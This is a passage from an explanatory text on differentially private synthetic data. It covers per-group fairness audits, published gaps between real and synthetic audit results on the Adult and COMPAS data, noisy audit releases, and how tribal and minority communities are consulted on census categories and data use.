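These risks apply only partly to private synthetic data. If a developer uses only the synthetic file, any correction is post-processing and can't weaken the privacy guarantee for the people whose records were used to make it. The risks return if the developer tunes the correction on real records, and the small group's records are then the most important to protect.

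### What an audit should report for each group

An average over all records can hide almost any harm to a group that makes up 2% of them. A useful audit of a synthetic training set would therefore give separate figures for each group:

| Figure for each group | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of the real and the synthetic records | The generator shrank or inflated the group |
| Errors in tables that combine the group with two other attributes | Relationships within the group came from the majority |
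| True and false positive rates on real people, after training on real and on synthetic records | The classifier became worse for the group, or flags almost nobody |
| Number of real test records, with confidence intervals | The group is too small for a verdict |
| The same results for a generator without privacy noise | The generator's structure caused the harm, not the noise |
| Success of membership inference attacks | The group's members have less protection than others |

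Calculating most of these figures requires real records. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* proposes a way for auditors to avoid keeping such records. An auditor would make a private synthetic copy of the real data, delete the original and test all future models on the copy. The experiments used a generator similar to MST, an epsilon of 1 and 100 synthetic copies for each model. The table shows some of the gaps between women and men, in percentage points.

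| Dataset and model | Gap measured | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | Share labelled high earners | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | True positive rate | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| Adult, logistic regression | Share of positive predictions that are right | 34.6 | 3.1 |
| COMPAS, random forest | True positive rate | 1.8 | 8.3 |

An auditor with only the synthetic copies would have missed three large gaps on the Adult data and reported one on COMPAS that was mostly absent from the real data. The paper still calls the copies a good approximation because the average difference over six measures was below 10 points for every model, which is a weak standard. The copies did best on a diabetes dataset, with an average difference of 0.8 points, but no real gap there was larger than 2.2 points.

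The likely cause is the same as for classifiers tested on synthetic data. A tree of two-attribute tables loses most links between sex and the attributes that a model uses, so the model's inputs are similar for women and men in the copy. Measuring sex and the outcome together made the copies more accurate, but the auditor can't measure sex together with the predictions of a model that doesn't exist yet.

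It is often better to keep the real test records in a secure place and add noise to the audit's results. In the hospital's test set, the classifier flagged 36 of the 60 minority patients with diabetes. If the hospital published the numbers of these patients flagged and missed, with noise added at an epsilon of 1, the noise would give the true positive rate an error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 6 points from having only 60 patients. Each new audit of the same patients would use more of the privacy budget, so the hospital would have to limit how many models it tests or collect new test records.

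### Who decides how a group's data are used

Many tribal nations claim the right to decide how others collect and use data about their citizens, an idea often called Indigenous data sovereignty. Differential privacy doesn't address this claim. It limits what a release reveals about any one person, but a differentially private release can still show that 30% of a community has diabetes. Insurers or employers could use that figure against every member, including those whose records weren't in the data. Most of the remedies above make such figures more accurate, which a community may not want.

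Before the 2020 census, the Bureau formally consulted tribal leaders about how their citizens describe themselves. As a result, it published figures for individual tribes instead of groupings of tribes. It also merged four codes for the Assiniboine and Sioux people of the Fort Peck Reservation in Montana into one. After discussions with the Sikh community, it counted Sikhs as a separate group for the first time, instead of as Asian Indians.

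Decisions like these can matter more than the noise. If a county had 15 people under each of four codes, all four groups would probably be missing from its table. If they shared a single code, the table would show a count of about 60, give or take 11. Splitting a group can remove its parts from the tables for small areas.

Although the Bureau consulted on categories, it still set the thresholds and the noise and decided what to publish. A community with more authority could choose which of its tables receive the most privacy budget, ask the Bureau not to publish figures on a sensitive subject, or hold the records itself and answer researchers' requests. It would have to decide before the release, because nobody can recall a synthetic file once others have copied it and trained models on it.

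This is easier for a tribe with a government than for speakers of a minority language among a hospital's patients, who have no one to represent them all. Members may also disagree. Some of the 200 minority speakers might want accurate diabetes figures to improve their care, while others fear the stigma, and the hospital can't satisfy both with a single file.
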